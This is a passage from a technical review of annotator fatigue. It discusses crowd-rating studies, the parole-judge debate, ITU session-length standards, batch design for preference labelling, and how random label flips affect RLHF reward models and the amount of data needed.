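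A steady pace does not guarantee steady attention, however, because someone who hurries from the first pair to the last will never appear to speed up. The fastest rater spent a median of 108 seconds on two stories of about 450 words each. Reading both at around 500 words a minute would fill that time and leave none for the six ratings. The researchers say their checks do not remove the concern that careless ratings contributed to the raters' low agreement. They could learn more by testing whether people's choices changed with time since their last break, or by repeating some early pairs near the end.

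### How the studies compare

The studies differ so much in time scale that their results cannot be averaged into a single rate of decline. Ling and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that compares work schedules using known scores.

| Study | Task | Time scale | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Rating search results | Hours within a session | Average score | Up 1.09 points out of 100 per hour |
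| Liao and colleagues | Questions about street images | Hours within a session | Disagreement with the majority | Odds down 39% by 1.6 hours, then rising; no reliable change in a second dataset |
| Ling and colleagues | Marking spoken English | Shifts of several hours | Accuracy against known scores | Better with shorter shifts or sessions; best with three two-hour sessions |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Comparing stories by language models | 60 pairs, about five hours of work | Time per pair | No rushing by an unusually fast rater |
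| Beck | Labelling hate speech | Position in the task | Share labelled hateful or offensive | Slightly lower |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Judging antithesis in papers | Two batches on different days | Share labelled annoying | From 5.6% to 10.0% for one annotator, flat within batches |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Labelling the sentiment of tweets | About ten weeks | Kappa | From 0.92 to 0.60 |
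| Hata and colleagues | Describing images and checking answers | Three to nine months | Agreement with the majority | Between 1.3 points lower and 0.9 points higher |

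## How to tell fatigue from practice, item order and a changing workforce

Most of the changes that researchers have found in annotators' work have several possible explanations. Over a session, workers gain practice, some of them leave, the items change and it gets later in the day. A graph of quality against time on task combines these effects with any fatigue, so neither a drop nor a flat line is enough to tell whether workers are tired.

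### What else changes during a session

Practice can hide fatigue. If people gain five percentage points of accuracy from an hour's practice and lose five through fatigue, their accuracy does not change. Data from a single session cannot separate the two effects, because time on task and total experience rise together. Only a break separates them, because it resets time on task to zero without resetting experience.

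Average accuracy can rise during a shift because less accurate workers leave. Suppose 50 careful annotators are right 95% of the time and 50 careless ones 75% of the time, for an average of 85%. If 40 of the careless ones go home, the average rises to 92%, although nobody's accuracy has changed. Even if everyone who stayed became five points less accurate, the average would be 87%, still higher than at the start. A similar problem occurs when a graph plots performance by items completed instead of minutes worked. Only the fastest people reach the 500th item in a shift, so the later points on the graph include only their work.

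Items may also get harder, for instance because annotators skip difficult ones and come back to them later. A random order prevents this on average, but it works less well if everyone gets the same random order. The hate speech experiment that Beck summarised, reported in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), randomly sorted 3,000 tweets into batches of 50, and 908 people each labelled one batch. "Hateful" labels fell by 2.8 percentage points between the first tweet and the fiftieth, and "offensive" labels fell by 4.5. But the 15 or so people who labelled a batch all saw its tweets in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position.

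This makes the result less certain than it looks. The published standard errors are what 44,550 independent labels would give, but those labels covered only 3,000 tweets. If two people's labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.4, the true standard errors would be about two and a half times as large. The fall in "offensive" labels would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and the fall in "hateful" labels could not be distinguished from chance at all.

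Time of day is also hard to separate from time spent working. If everyone starts at nine, the third hour of work is always the hour before noon. At Bing, scores varied more with the time of day than with time in the session. Thomas and colleagues also found differences of up to two points between days of the week, which varied by country. Judges in the United States gave sharply higher scores at weekends, while judges in Spain gave very low ones on Mondays. Outside commitments matter over longer periods too. Agreement among the Setswana annotators fell while their university deadlines accumulated.

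### The parole rulings

The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 Israeli parole rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour was about 65% at the start of each session, fell nearly to zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the meal.

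Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another wears judges out, and that a worn-out judge takes the easier course of leaving the prisoner's situation as it is. Refusals did seem to be easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. (Almost half of these "refusals" were postponements, which also left the prisoner where they were.)

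The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the severity of the crime, previous prison terms, time served and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They also tested whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings. If so, a judge who had already granted many requests should have become less likely to grant the next one, but such judges became more likely to grant it.

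The study offers little evidence that hunger affected the judges' rulings, although it is famous for that explanation. When the researchers put both elapsed time and number of cases into one model, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. Hunger should depend on elapsed time. However, the two measures were closely correlated, so this comparison is not decisive.

In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell University, suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

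Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order was not random. Judges might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. Those prisoners win parole less often, so the rate would fall during a session even if the judge did not tire. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend persisted when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but they did not report whether it became smaller.

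### A judge who plans ahead

Even with cases in random order, the graph would slope downwards if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors. The judge works for up to an hour and, if the next case would run over, takes a break and hears that case first in the next session.

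Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the time left in a session. With five minutes left, the simulated judge could finish 12% of the cases that deserved a favourable ruling and 46% of the others. Favourable cases made up 36% of the total, but they would be about 13% of the cases short enough to hear. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the favourable rate there. Postponing them changes the mix of cases heard, much as departing workers change the mix of people being measured.

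The simulated rate began at about 45% and fell towards zero. Danziger and colleagues had also left the last 5% of each session's cases out of their graph because there were few at the later positions. Glöckner showed that this omission makes the artificial slope steeper. The omission and a slight correlation between successive rulings together produce a drop of roughly 15 percentage points, even if the judge cannot guess how long the next case will take.

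Glöckner estimated that such planning and trimming could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, which is only part of the original drop. Judges would seldom hold a case over until the next morning, so this explanation works least well for the first cases of the day, which also succeeded unusually often.

The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is an effect of almost two standard deviations, whereas the large replications of ego depletion found almost no effect.

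### New rulings from the same boards

Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), using new data on 804 rulings from 82 days between 2005 and 2008. The parole rate again fell as the session went on, but from about 60% to around 30% instead of to nearly zero. After they accounted for the judge, session, weekday and prisoner's record, each later place in the session cut the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

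Lawyers explain only part of this. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and having one raised the chance of parole by 18 points. Together, these effects would produce a difference of about three points in parole rates between the first three cases and the rest.

Planning does not seem to explain all of the slope either. If judges were avoiding long cases before a break, the slope should largely disappear when the end of each session is excluded. But it was about as steep when Meier and colleagues excluded the last five minutes, and smaller but still substantial when they excluded the last three cases. They also found no sign that later cases were shorter, though this check is weak because the estimate is also consistent with cases getting a quarter of a minute shorter with each place in the order.

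The order of cases remains the weak point. In 2011 the researchers wrote that the order depended on when the lawyers arrived. In 2025 they wrote that officials said the prison service had set it at random, although late vans and lawyers could change it. Of the 12 characteristics the researchers checked, only having a lawyer varied reliably with a prisoner's place in the session. However, a case file may omit things that a judge can see.

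Another reason for caution is that prisoners were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison with each later place in a session. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the extra time that later prisoners spent in prison. For that to be the whole explanation, parole would have to cut a prisoner's chance of returning by about 64 points, but only 42% of all the prisoners returned. The estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller. But riskier prisoners may also have tended to come later, in which case the judges were partly right to refuse them. Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to fully account for their results.

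The rulings probably become harsher between breaks, but much less than the famous graph suggests. Neither dataset includes the correct ruling for each case, so they can't show whether the judges became less accurate or only stricter.

### The pull of the previous item

Crowd workers can be influenced by their previous answer, like the relevance judges who tended to repeat their last label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested for this in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* by predicting each label from the worker's previous label and the correct answer. If workers judge each item on its own merits, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

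They found that workers' answers could shift away from the previous one or towards it. When workers had to say which of two events happened first, the more accurate ones tended to switch answers from one item to the next. Their odds of choosing one answer were 43% lower if they had just chosen it than if they had just chosen the other. These workers may have expected the answers to alternate, like a gambler who thinks red is due after a run of black. When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved slightly towards the previous one. For the best workers, a score was 0.03 standard deviations higher when the previous score was one standard deviation higher.

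Among these workers, the pull weakened over the 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, which suggests they were still settling on a scale at the beginning. If they had been relying more on their previous answer as they tired, the pull should have grown. The pull was much stronger (0.19) among workers whose ratings had failed quality checks, and it did not weaken.

Adding more workers doesn't remove the error from item order if they all see the same sequence. A single worker scored translations 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this difference only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that these errors cancel out.

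### Marking from A to Z

University grading allows a much larger test, because the software puts students in alphabetical order. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks from Canvas, a system for handing in and grading coursework, at a large American university. Work marked later received lower scores and less polite comments, and students complained about those marks more often.

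This alone would be weak evidence of fatigue. Pei and colleagues ordered the essays by when a teacher last changed each mark, so an essay set aside because it was confusing counts as late. Complaints are also a doubtful measure of bad marking, since low marks lead to complaints even when they are fair.

Surnames allow a better test because a student's initial does not depend on the quality of a particular essay. When teachers marked in alphabetical order, students with the initial A were eighth on average, and those with Z were fortieth. Students late in the alphabet got lower marks this way than when teachers marked in a roughly random order. When teachers worked backwards from Z, the disadvantage moved to students early in the alphabet, which would not have happened if students with late initials simply wrote worse essays.

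According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, students with initials from U to Z scored about 0.6 points out of 100 lower than those with initials from A to E. This effect is small and in the opposite direction to the drift at Bing, where scores rose.

The test is only partial because teachers chose their own order, whereas software assigned the direction at random in the English mammography trial. Teachers who work backwards may differ in other ways. The test also cannot separate fatigue from other effects of position, because even a teacher who is not tired might become stricter after reading several excellent essays.

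### A design that separates the causes

To separate these causes, researchers need to control the order of items and the length of sessions, not just record them. Four features do most of the work:

- **A separate random order for each worker.** Hard items are then no more likely to come late than early, and each item follows many different ones.
- **Gold and repeated items throughout the session.** Gold items measure accuracy. Repeated items measure consistency where there is no agreed answer.
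- **Session lengths that the researcher assigns at random.** People who choose their own hours tend to stop when they are tired or doing badly. Anyone who leaves early should still count as a member of the group they started in.
- **A log of real breaks.** It should include work in other applications.

If people label the same items early in a session and again near the end, a consistent shift between the two sets of labels shows that their standard has moved. To find out whether tired people are less consistent, the researcher should show some items early in two different sessions and others late in two different sessions, then compare how often the labels match in each group.

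Start times should vary as well, so that the third hour of work does not always fall at the same time of day.

Randomly assigned breaks make the design stronger. Suppose everyone works for 45 minutes, then half of them rest for ten minutes while the others keep working and rest later. Both groups begin their next 15 minutes of work with the same experience and, on average, judge the same items. The rest should reduce fatigue without undoing the effects of practice. If the rested group scores better, that would be good evidence of fatigue, though people may also reset their standards when they return from a break. Assigned breaks would also have avoided the problem Glöckner identified, because the parole judges could not have chosen when to stop.

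### A model for the results

Researchers can estimate the separate effects with a mixed-effects model. It combines effects that apply to everyone, such as that of an hour's work, with differences between individual workers and items. For gold items with a yes-or-no answer, a suitable model is:

z(p) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂E + b₃L + (d₀ + d₁T + d₂E)G + w + q

Here p is the probability that the worker says "yes", and z is the same conversion as in the formulas for d′ and c. T is time on task in hours. E is total experience, which rises by 1 each time the number of items doubles. L is 1 if the worker's previous label was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". G is +½ for targets and −½ for non-targets, so the terms in brackets equal d′.

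| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₁ | Change in readiness to say "yes" per hour on task. A negative value means that the criterion rises by that amount. |
| d₁ | Change in discrimination (d′) per hour on task |
| b₂ and d₂ | Changes in readiness and discrimination with each doubling of experience |
| b₃ | Pull of the previous label. A positive value means that people tend to repeat it, and a negative value that they tend to switch. |
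| w | How readily this worker says "yes" compared with others |
| q | How readily this item draws a "yes" compared with others of its kind |

The remaining terms, b₀ and d₀, set the starting levels. Suppose a judge starts with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the estimates are b₁ = −0.10 and d₁ = 0. After an hour, other things being equal, the hit rate falls to about 83% and the false alarm rate to about 4%, while d′ stays the same.

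Leaving out w would distort b₃. Some people say "yes" more than others, so their "yes" labels follow one another more often, and b₃ would count this as an effect of the previous label. The model should also let b₁ and d₁ vary between workers, because some people tire faster. Otherwise the average effects will look more certain than they are. Terms for the hour and the day can account for any hour or day effects that the staggered start times don't remove.

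For ordinary items without a known answer, G is missing, so the bracketed terms must be dropped. The model can then show that people say "yes" less often, but not whether their ability to tell "yes" items from "no" items has changed.

### How many gold items it takes

Gold items are expensive because somebody has to establish the answers, so projects tend to use few of them. Suppose each session consists of one batch with two gold items, one near the start and one near the end, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85% between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of gold items needed at each end is:

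n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 683

Each batch supplies one early and one late item, so the project needs 683 batches, or more than 34,000 judgements at 50 items per batch. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only 197 batches.

Spreading the gold items evenly through the session requires more of them than placing them only at the two ends. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 85%, items in the middle add little information about the difference between the ends, and fitting a line to the results would take about 4,100 gold items, or 2,060 batches. But testing only the ends would miss a dip in the middle, and workers might learn where to expect the tests.

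These figures apply only if the answers are independent. A project needs more batches if some workers decline much faster than others, or if it reuses a few unusually easy or hard gold items.

An analyst can learn almost nothing about one person from so few gold items. Someone who completes 20 batches will see 20 early gold items and 20 late ones. If their accuracy fell from 90% on the early items to 85% on the late ones, they would get 17 of the late ones right instead of 18.

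### Warning signs in the logs

Because gold items are scarce, managers often look for signs of fatigue in the ordinary records. These signs can help identify sessions worth checking more closely, but none measures fatigue directly.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | That someone answered too fast to have read the item | Whether a gradual speed-up comes from practice or haste |
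| Long runs of one label | That someone may be pressing the same key without looking | Carelessness, if that label is common |
| Falling agreement | That people's standards have moved apart, or that the items have become more ambiguous | Which person changed, or whether everyone drifted together |
| Self-report | Tiredness, boredom or distress | Whether accuracy has fallen |

Time per item is most useful alongside gold items, because people who speed up through practice should stay accurate, while those who rush should make more errors.

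How many identical labels in a row should cause concern depends on how common the label is. If 90% of items are harmless and arrive in random order, an attentive annotator will routinely label ten in a row "harmless". If people compare two answers in random positions, choosing the left one ten times in a row is more suspicious. Still, over 500 comparisons, an attentive person has nearly a 40% chance of choosing the same side at least ten times in a row.

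Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. The airport screeners' detection held up despite their distress, while the programmers did not notice that they were missing more in the last file. Asking people how they feel helps protect their wellbeing, but it is a poor way to find out when their judgements have changed.

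## How judging work is divided into batches

Because it is hard to tell when someone's judgements have started to change, most projects decide in advance how much work to hand out at once. The clearest written rule comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which sets standards for experiments in which people score pictures and sound. Its standard for television pictures, BT.500, limits a session to half an hour.

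### The half-hour rule for pictures and sound

Under ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the full text of BT.500, a person's first session begins with about five warm-up items and later sessions with about three. Experimenters discard these scores because people are still settling on a scale. The remaining items appear in a random order that balances any effects of tiredness across sessions. Experimenters can repeat some items in a later session to check whether people still score them the same.

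Test designers balance the viewing order because a time limit may not prevent every change in scoring. Suppose scores rise steadily by one point over a session, and everyone sees the pictures from system A in the first half and those from system B in the second. B will score half a point higher even if the two are equally good. If half the viewers see B first, the advantage disappears. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* found that ratings of artificial background sounds did rise slightly towards the end of a long test, perhaps because listeners had got used to the flaws.

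BT.500 cites no study for the half-hour limit, and the ITU's rules for listening tests are no better supported. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), which covers defects that people can barely hear, limits a session to 20 or 30 minutes, followed by a rest of at least the same length. It also recommends no more than 10 to 15 comparisons per session because "experience suggests" this number.

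ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) is for larger, more obvious defects, and it relaxes many of the other requirements. Yet its limit is shorter, at 15 to 20 minutes without interruption. If the limits came from measurements of declining performance, the harder task would presumably have the shorter one. (Listeners in the harder test do control their own pace, which may make it less tiring.)

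P.910 is the ITU's standard for video on computers and phones. Its 2023 edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, has separate clauses on fatigue, pilot studies and breaks, and the ITU approved a newer edition in July 2026. According to *history of p910*, by the US government agency NTIA, P.910 absorbed an earlier standard, P.913. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) cites P.913 for the warning that more than an hour and a half of rating may cause fatigue and boredom. That figure refers to total rating time, so individual sessions can be much shorter. The researchers in the 2019 study spread 252 minutes of video over four days, with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes.

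### What video researchers do in practice

Some experimenters follow the half-hour rule closely. *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021) tested 437 distorted videos. The videos averaged 5.6 seconds, and people took about six seconds to score each one, so the whole set would take about 90 minutes. The study split the set into three sessions at least 24 hours apart. Each session contained 145 or 146 distorted videos and 15 undistorted originals, which comes to 31 minutes at 11.6 seconds per video.

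*TDMD* (2023), a study of animated 3D models, used much smaller batches in sessions of about the same length. Each of its 303 samples took 30 seconds to show, so the researchers divided them into 12 groups of 25 to 30 and aimed for sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. Most viewers were new to this kind of test, and each saw only some of the groups.

Other studies spread the work over many days. In *A Multi-annotated and Multi-modal Dataset for Wide-angle Video Quality Assessment* (2025), 22 people each watched 20 sets of 50 videos, with 24 hours between sets, so the experiment took each of them almost three weeks. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos* (2020) also kept sessions at least a day apart, but some lasted up to 40 minutes. Participants received training only before their first session, although BT.500 recommends a few warm-up items every time people return.

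A batch can also be far longer than any recommended session. *FVQ* (2025) built a collection of 20,000 face videos. It followed BT.500 in other respects but gave people batches of 500 videos, two per half day. Finishing a batch in half an hour would mean watching and scoring a video every 3.6 seconds. The batches almost certainly took much longer, so people's time on task depended on when they chose to stop within a batch.

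Eye strain and motion sickness from headsets are an additional reason to keep sessions short in virtual reality experiments. *Assessing Visual Quality of Omnidirectional Videos* (2017) let people wear the headset for at most 30 minutes before taking it off for at least three. It described 30 minutes as the lower end of the recommended duration for ordinary video, but BT.500 gives 30 minutes as the maximum. *Perceptual Quality Assessment of Virtual Reality Videos in the Wild* (2022) divided 502 videos into eight sessions of about 60 and let people take a break whenever they wanted.

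All these researchers were measuring video quality, so their session lengths are precautions rather than findings about fatigue. Limits that protect people from motion sickness are also a poor guide to how long someone can read text.

### Batches of translations and chatbot answers

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have often defined a batch by the number of items instead. At the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition between translation systems, crowd workers scored translations in sets of 100. According to *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation*, by Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 70 of these were ordinary translations and 30 were there to check the workers. The 30 checks were ten exact repeats, ten deliberately damaged translations, and ten human translations. Someone who scored the damaged translations no lower than the undamaged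 versions was probably not reading carefully.

Batches with the same number of items can take very different amounts of time to judge. At 15 seconds per translation, a set of 100 takes 25 minutes, but at 45 seconds it takes an hour and a quarter. The difference is even larger for language model answers, which may range from one sentence to several pages.

The method of comparison also affects how long a session lasts. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four methods for judging the same eight texts on several qualities, such as correctness and readability.

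| Method | What each person judged | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Eight texts, one at a time | 26 minutes |
| Agreeing or disagreeing that a text has a quality | Eight texts, one at a time | 33 minutes |
| Choosing the best and worst | 28 sets of four texts | 38 minutes |
| Choosing between two | 28 pairs of texts | 61 minutes |

Three of the five people interviewed about comparing pairs found the process tedious or exhausting, and some participants had begun to skim. The skimming may not have been careless, since each text appeared in seven pairs and someone reading it for the seventh time hardly needs to read every word. The experiment also cannot show that an hour is too long, because the methods differed in more than length.

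The session was long partly because everyone had to compare every pair of texts. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for eight texts to 66 for twelve. At the same 2.2 minutes per pair, twelve texts would take almost two and a half hours. Two sessions of 14 pairs would have kept Popp and colleagues' participants to about 31 minutes at a time. Another option is to give each person only some of the pairs.

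Companies that supply annotators also repeat the half-hour figure. OpenTrain AI's *Sourcing RLHF Preference Data That Works* (2025), a guide to collecting people's preferences between model answers, warns about annotators "whose quality degrades after 30 minutes", but offers no measurements and cites no study. OpenTrain AI could test the claim fairly easily, because it already recommends including gold and repeated items in the work.

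### Building a batch step by step

Suppose a project needs people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. It would first time a pilot in which perhaps ten people each judge a few dozen real pairs. The mean time per pair is more useful than the median, because a few very long answers can add several minutes to a batch while barely changing the median. The mean should exclude each person's first 10 or 15 pairs. People speed up a great deal over these, as they did in the content moderation study, so including them would make the batches too short.

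Half an hour is a reasonable starting length for a session, provided that the project tests it. If a pair takes 75 seconds in the pilot, a 30-minute session fits 24 pairs. Someone who needs 100 seconds per pair would take 40 minutes, so it helps if the software can end the batch at the first opportunity after half an hour and give the remaining pairs to someone else.

Some of the 24 places have to go to pairs that produce no new labels:

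- Three warm-up pairs come first. At Bing, the first label in a session influenced later ones until soon after the tenth, so three will probably remove only part of this effect. But discarding ten would leave room for only ten new labels.
- Two gold pairs follow, one early and one late, in positions that vary from batch to batch. This is about 8% of the batch, within the 5–10% that OpenTrain AI recommends.
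- Two pairs return from an earlier batch. Swapping the left and right answers makes them harder to recognise.

That leaves 17 new labels. A 60-minute batch holds 48 pairs and can have twice as many gold and repeated pairs, but still needs only three warm-ups.

| | 30-minute batch | 60-minute batch |
|---|---|---|
| Total pairs | 24 | 48 |
| Warm-up pairs | 3 | 3 |
| Gold pairs | 2 | 4 |
| Repeated pairs | 2 | 4 |
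| New labels | 17 | 37 |
| New labels per hour of work | 34 | 37 |
| New labels per hour, counting a 10-minute break after each batch | 25.5 | 31.7 |

The longer batch produces about 9% more labels per hour of work than the shorter one, because people do fewer warm-ups. If the project also pays for breaks, the longer batch produces 24% more labels per paid hour. The ITU's rule for listening tests, which requires a half-hour rest after every half-hour batch, would be much more expensive because it would leave only 17 new labels per hour.

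At first, the repeated pairs show little about any one person. OpenTrain AI suggests investigating annotators who give the same answer to repeated gold items less than 85% of the time. Twenty batches would provide 40 repeats, and an annotator who is normally consistent on 90% of repeats would still have about a one in ten chance of falling below 85% through bad luck. In a team of 30 such annotators, about three would fall below the threshold this way, so a low score should lead to a closer look, not dismissal.

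The order needs to differ for each person. BT.500 suggests Graeco-Latin squares, grids that help spread conditions evenly over positions. A simpler version works for three annotators who judge the same 17 new pairs. The project divides the pairs into groups A, B and C and shuffles the pairs within each group. One person judges the groups in the order ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Every pair then comes early for one person, in the middle for another and late for the third. Each model's answers should also appear about equally often in all three groups, or a change in people's standards could look like a difference between models.

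The last step is to set the length of breaks and a daily cap. Ten-minute breaks between batches are common, but there is little evidence for any particular cap. The best TOEFL raters worked six hours a day in two-hour sessions, while several of the video studies allowed only one session a day. Six half-hour batches would be a cautious start, giving three hours of judging and 102 new labels per person per day.

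With this design, collecting three labels for each of 10,000 pairs would take 1,765 batches, or 294 days of one person's work. A team of 15 could finish in about 20 working days. With 60-minute batches and the same three hours of judging a day, the total would be 270 person-days. The shorter batches would add less than two days for the team, a small delay worth accepting if there is a real chance that people judge less well in the second half-hour.

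Some researchers have proposed replacing fixed schedules with software that decides who should judge the next item. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that considered each annotator's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It led to fewer labelling errors than a system that ignored mood and fatigue. But the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua had programmed fatigue to worsen their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows that software could use such an effect if it existed, but not whether real annotators tire in this way.

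### Diversions and interruptions in crowd work

An alternative to a full break every half-hour is to put very short breaks into long runs of work. Rzeszotarski and colleagues proposed this for crowd work in 2013. *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea with short, entertaining diversions on Mechanical Turk. The diversions made workers stay longer, but their work quality stayed about the same.

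This is useful to a project that keeps losing trained people. It is weaker evidence that a diversion restores attention, because restored attention should have improved the work. However, diversions may have improved some workers' judgments while also keeping bored workers who would otherwise have left, and those workers could have lowered the average quality enough to hide the improvement.

Interruptions also slow workers down. In *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work*, Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied 338 crowd workers who did small tasks with delays between them or in an unnatural order. A long delay between two related tasks made people up to 102% slower, and switching between different kinds of task made them up to 57% slower.

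In the example batches, a delay would matter little if it affected only the first pair after a break. That pair would take about 150 seconds instead of 75, but because it is a warm-up, no new label would be affected. Frequent task-switching would slow the work much more. If every pair took 57% longer, half an hour would be enough for 15 pairs instead of 24, and only eight of the 15 would produce new labels. A manager who wants to relieve boredom would therefore do better to change the task between batches than within them. The change should not replace the break, though, because switching tasks restored performance much less than rest did in Helton and Russell's experiments.

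### How batching fails

Limiting batch size does not limit time on task if people can start the next batch straight away, as English mammogram readers often did. Software can lock the next batch for ten minutes, but crowd workers can spend those minutes on another client's tasks. A project that wants people to rest has to give them an incentive to do so.

Paying by the item discourages breaks. Someone who works for 30 minutes and then rests for ten is unpaid for a quarter of the time, so skipping the breaks would raise their hourly earnings by a third. The project can remove this incentive by paying for the breaks directly. Raising the rate per item by a third would make up for the lost income, but people would still earn more by skipping breaks.

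Breaks may also shift annotators' standards, as they seem to have done with mammogram readers. If one annotator takes a break every half-hour and another works for three hours straight, they may end up applying different standards even if they started with the same ones. Giving everyone the same schedule prevents this difference. Spreading each model's answers over several sessions also helps.

For scores on a scale, the ITU's rules for listening tests include a correction for differences between people. It applies when the scale has no labelled points in the middle, and it adjusts each person's scores in a session to match the average and spread of the whole group:

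adjusted score = (score − person's session average) ÷ person's session spread × group's session spread + group's session average

Suppose a strict listener's scores in a session average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while the group's scores average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The listener's score of 4.0 becomes (4.0 − 3.2) ÷ 0.8 × 1.0 + 3.6, or 4.6. This adjustment removes a difference in overall strictness, but not a drift in the listener's scoring within the session.

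The correction works only if annotators judge the same or very similar items. If item quality has a spread of 1.0, the average quality of a batch of 17 randomly chosen items will typically differ from the overall average by about a quarter of a point through chance alone. If each annotator has different items, the correction will raise the scores of a batch of unusually poor answers as if the annotator had been strict.

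Small batches can also give people too narrow a view of the material. If answers are scored one at a time and 10% are seriously bad, a batch with 17 new answers has a 17% chance of containing no seriously bad ones, compared with 2% for a batch with 37. An annotator who sees only decent answers may start giving low scores to average ones. BT.500 advises against treating scores as absolute measures of quality because they depend on the range of items that people see.

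The ITU recommends showing the full range of quality in every session, or at least some examples from both ends of the scale. Experimenters can label these examples as extremes or mix them in without comment. The warm-up items are well suited to this because the project discards their scores. Showing one poor, one average and one excellent answer, in a different order each time, would remind people of the whole scale before their scores start to count.

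## Effects on preference data, reward models and evaluation scores

Developers use people's judgements of chatbot answers to train language models and to decide which of two models is better. If people judge answers differently the longer they work, this can affect how a trained model behaves or which model a company releases.

### From preference labels to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

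p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. p is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

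A rater contributes only a recorded choice, so a tired rater's mistake counts as much as a fresh rater's considered judgement. The effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are random or favour a particular kind of answer.

### Random flips

Suppose attentive raters would choose answer A with probability p, and a lapse reverses the recorded choice with probability ε, the flip rate. The record can show A for two reasons. Either the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the rater preferred B and a flip occurred, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding these gives the recorded preference:

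p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula. If the flip probability ε is below one half, flips move every preference towards 50% but never past it, so the better answer still gets the majority if there are enough labels.

Flips increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. When a pair is nearly even, they multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε but barely change the random variation, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)². The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, for a pair in which attentive raters would choose A 55% of the time.

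| Flip rate, ε | Recorded preference for A | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 784 |
| 5% | 54.5% | 968 |
| 10% | 54.0% | 1,225 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 3,136 |
| 30% | 52.0% | 4,900 |

A rise in the flip rate from 25% to 30% increases the number of labels needed by 56%, while a rise from 5% to 10% increases it by 27%. The same amount of fatigue therefore increases the number of labels needed by a larger percentage when raters already make many mistakes.

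A project could easily overlook the larger increase because it only slightly reduces how often raters agree. On pairs so clear that attentive raters would always agree, two raters who each have a flip rate of 25% agree 62.5% of the time. At 30%, they agree 58% of the time.

Chowdhury and colleagues also show how to correct for random flips in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their correction subtracts the average effect of the flips, which requires a good estimate of the flip rate. It cannot recover the lost information, so the project still has to collect more labels.

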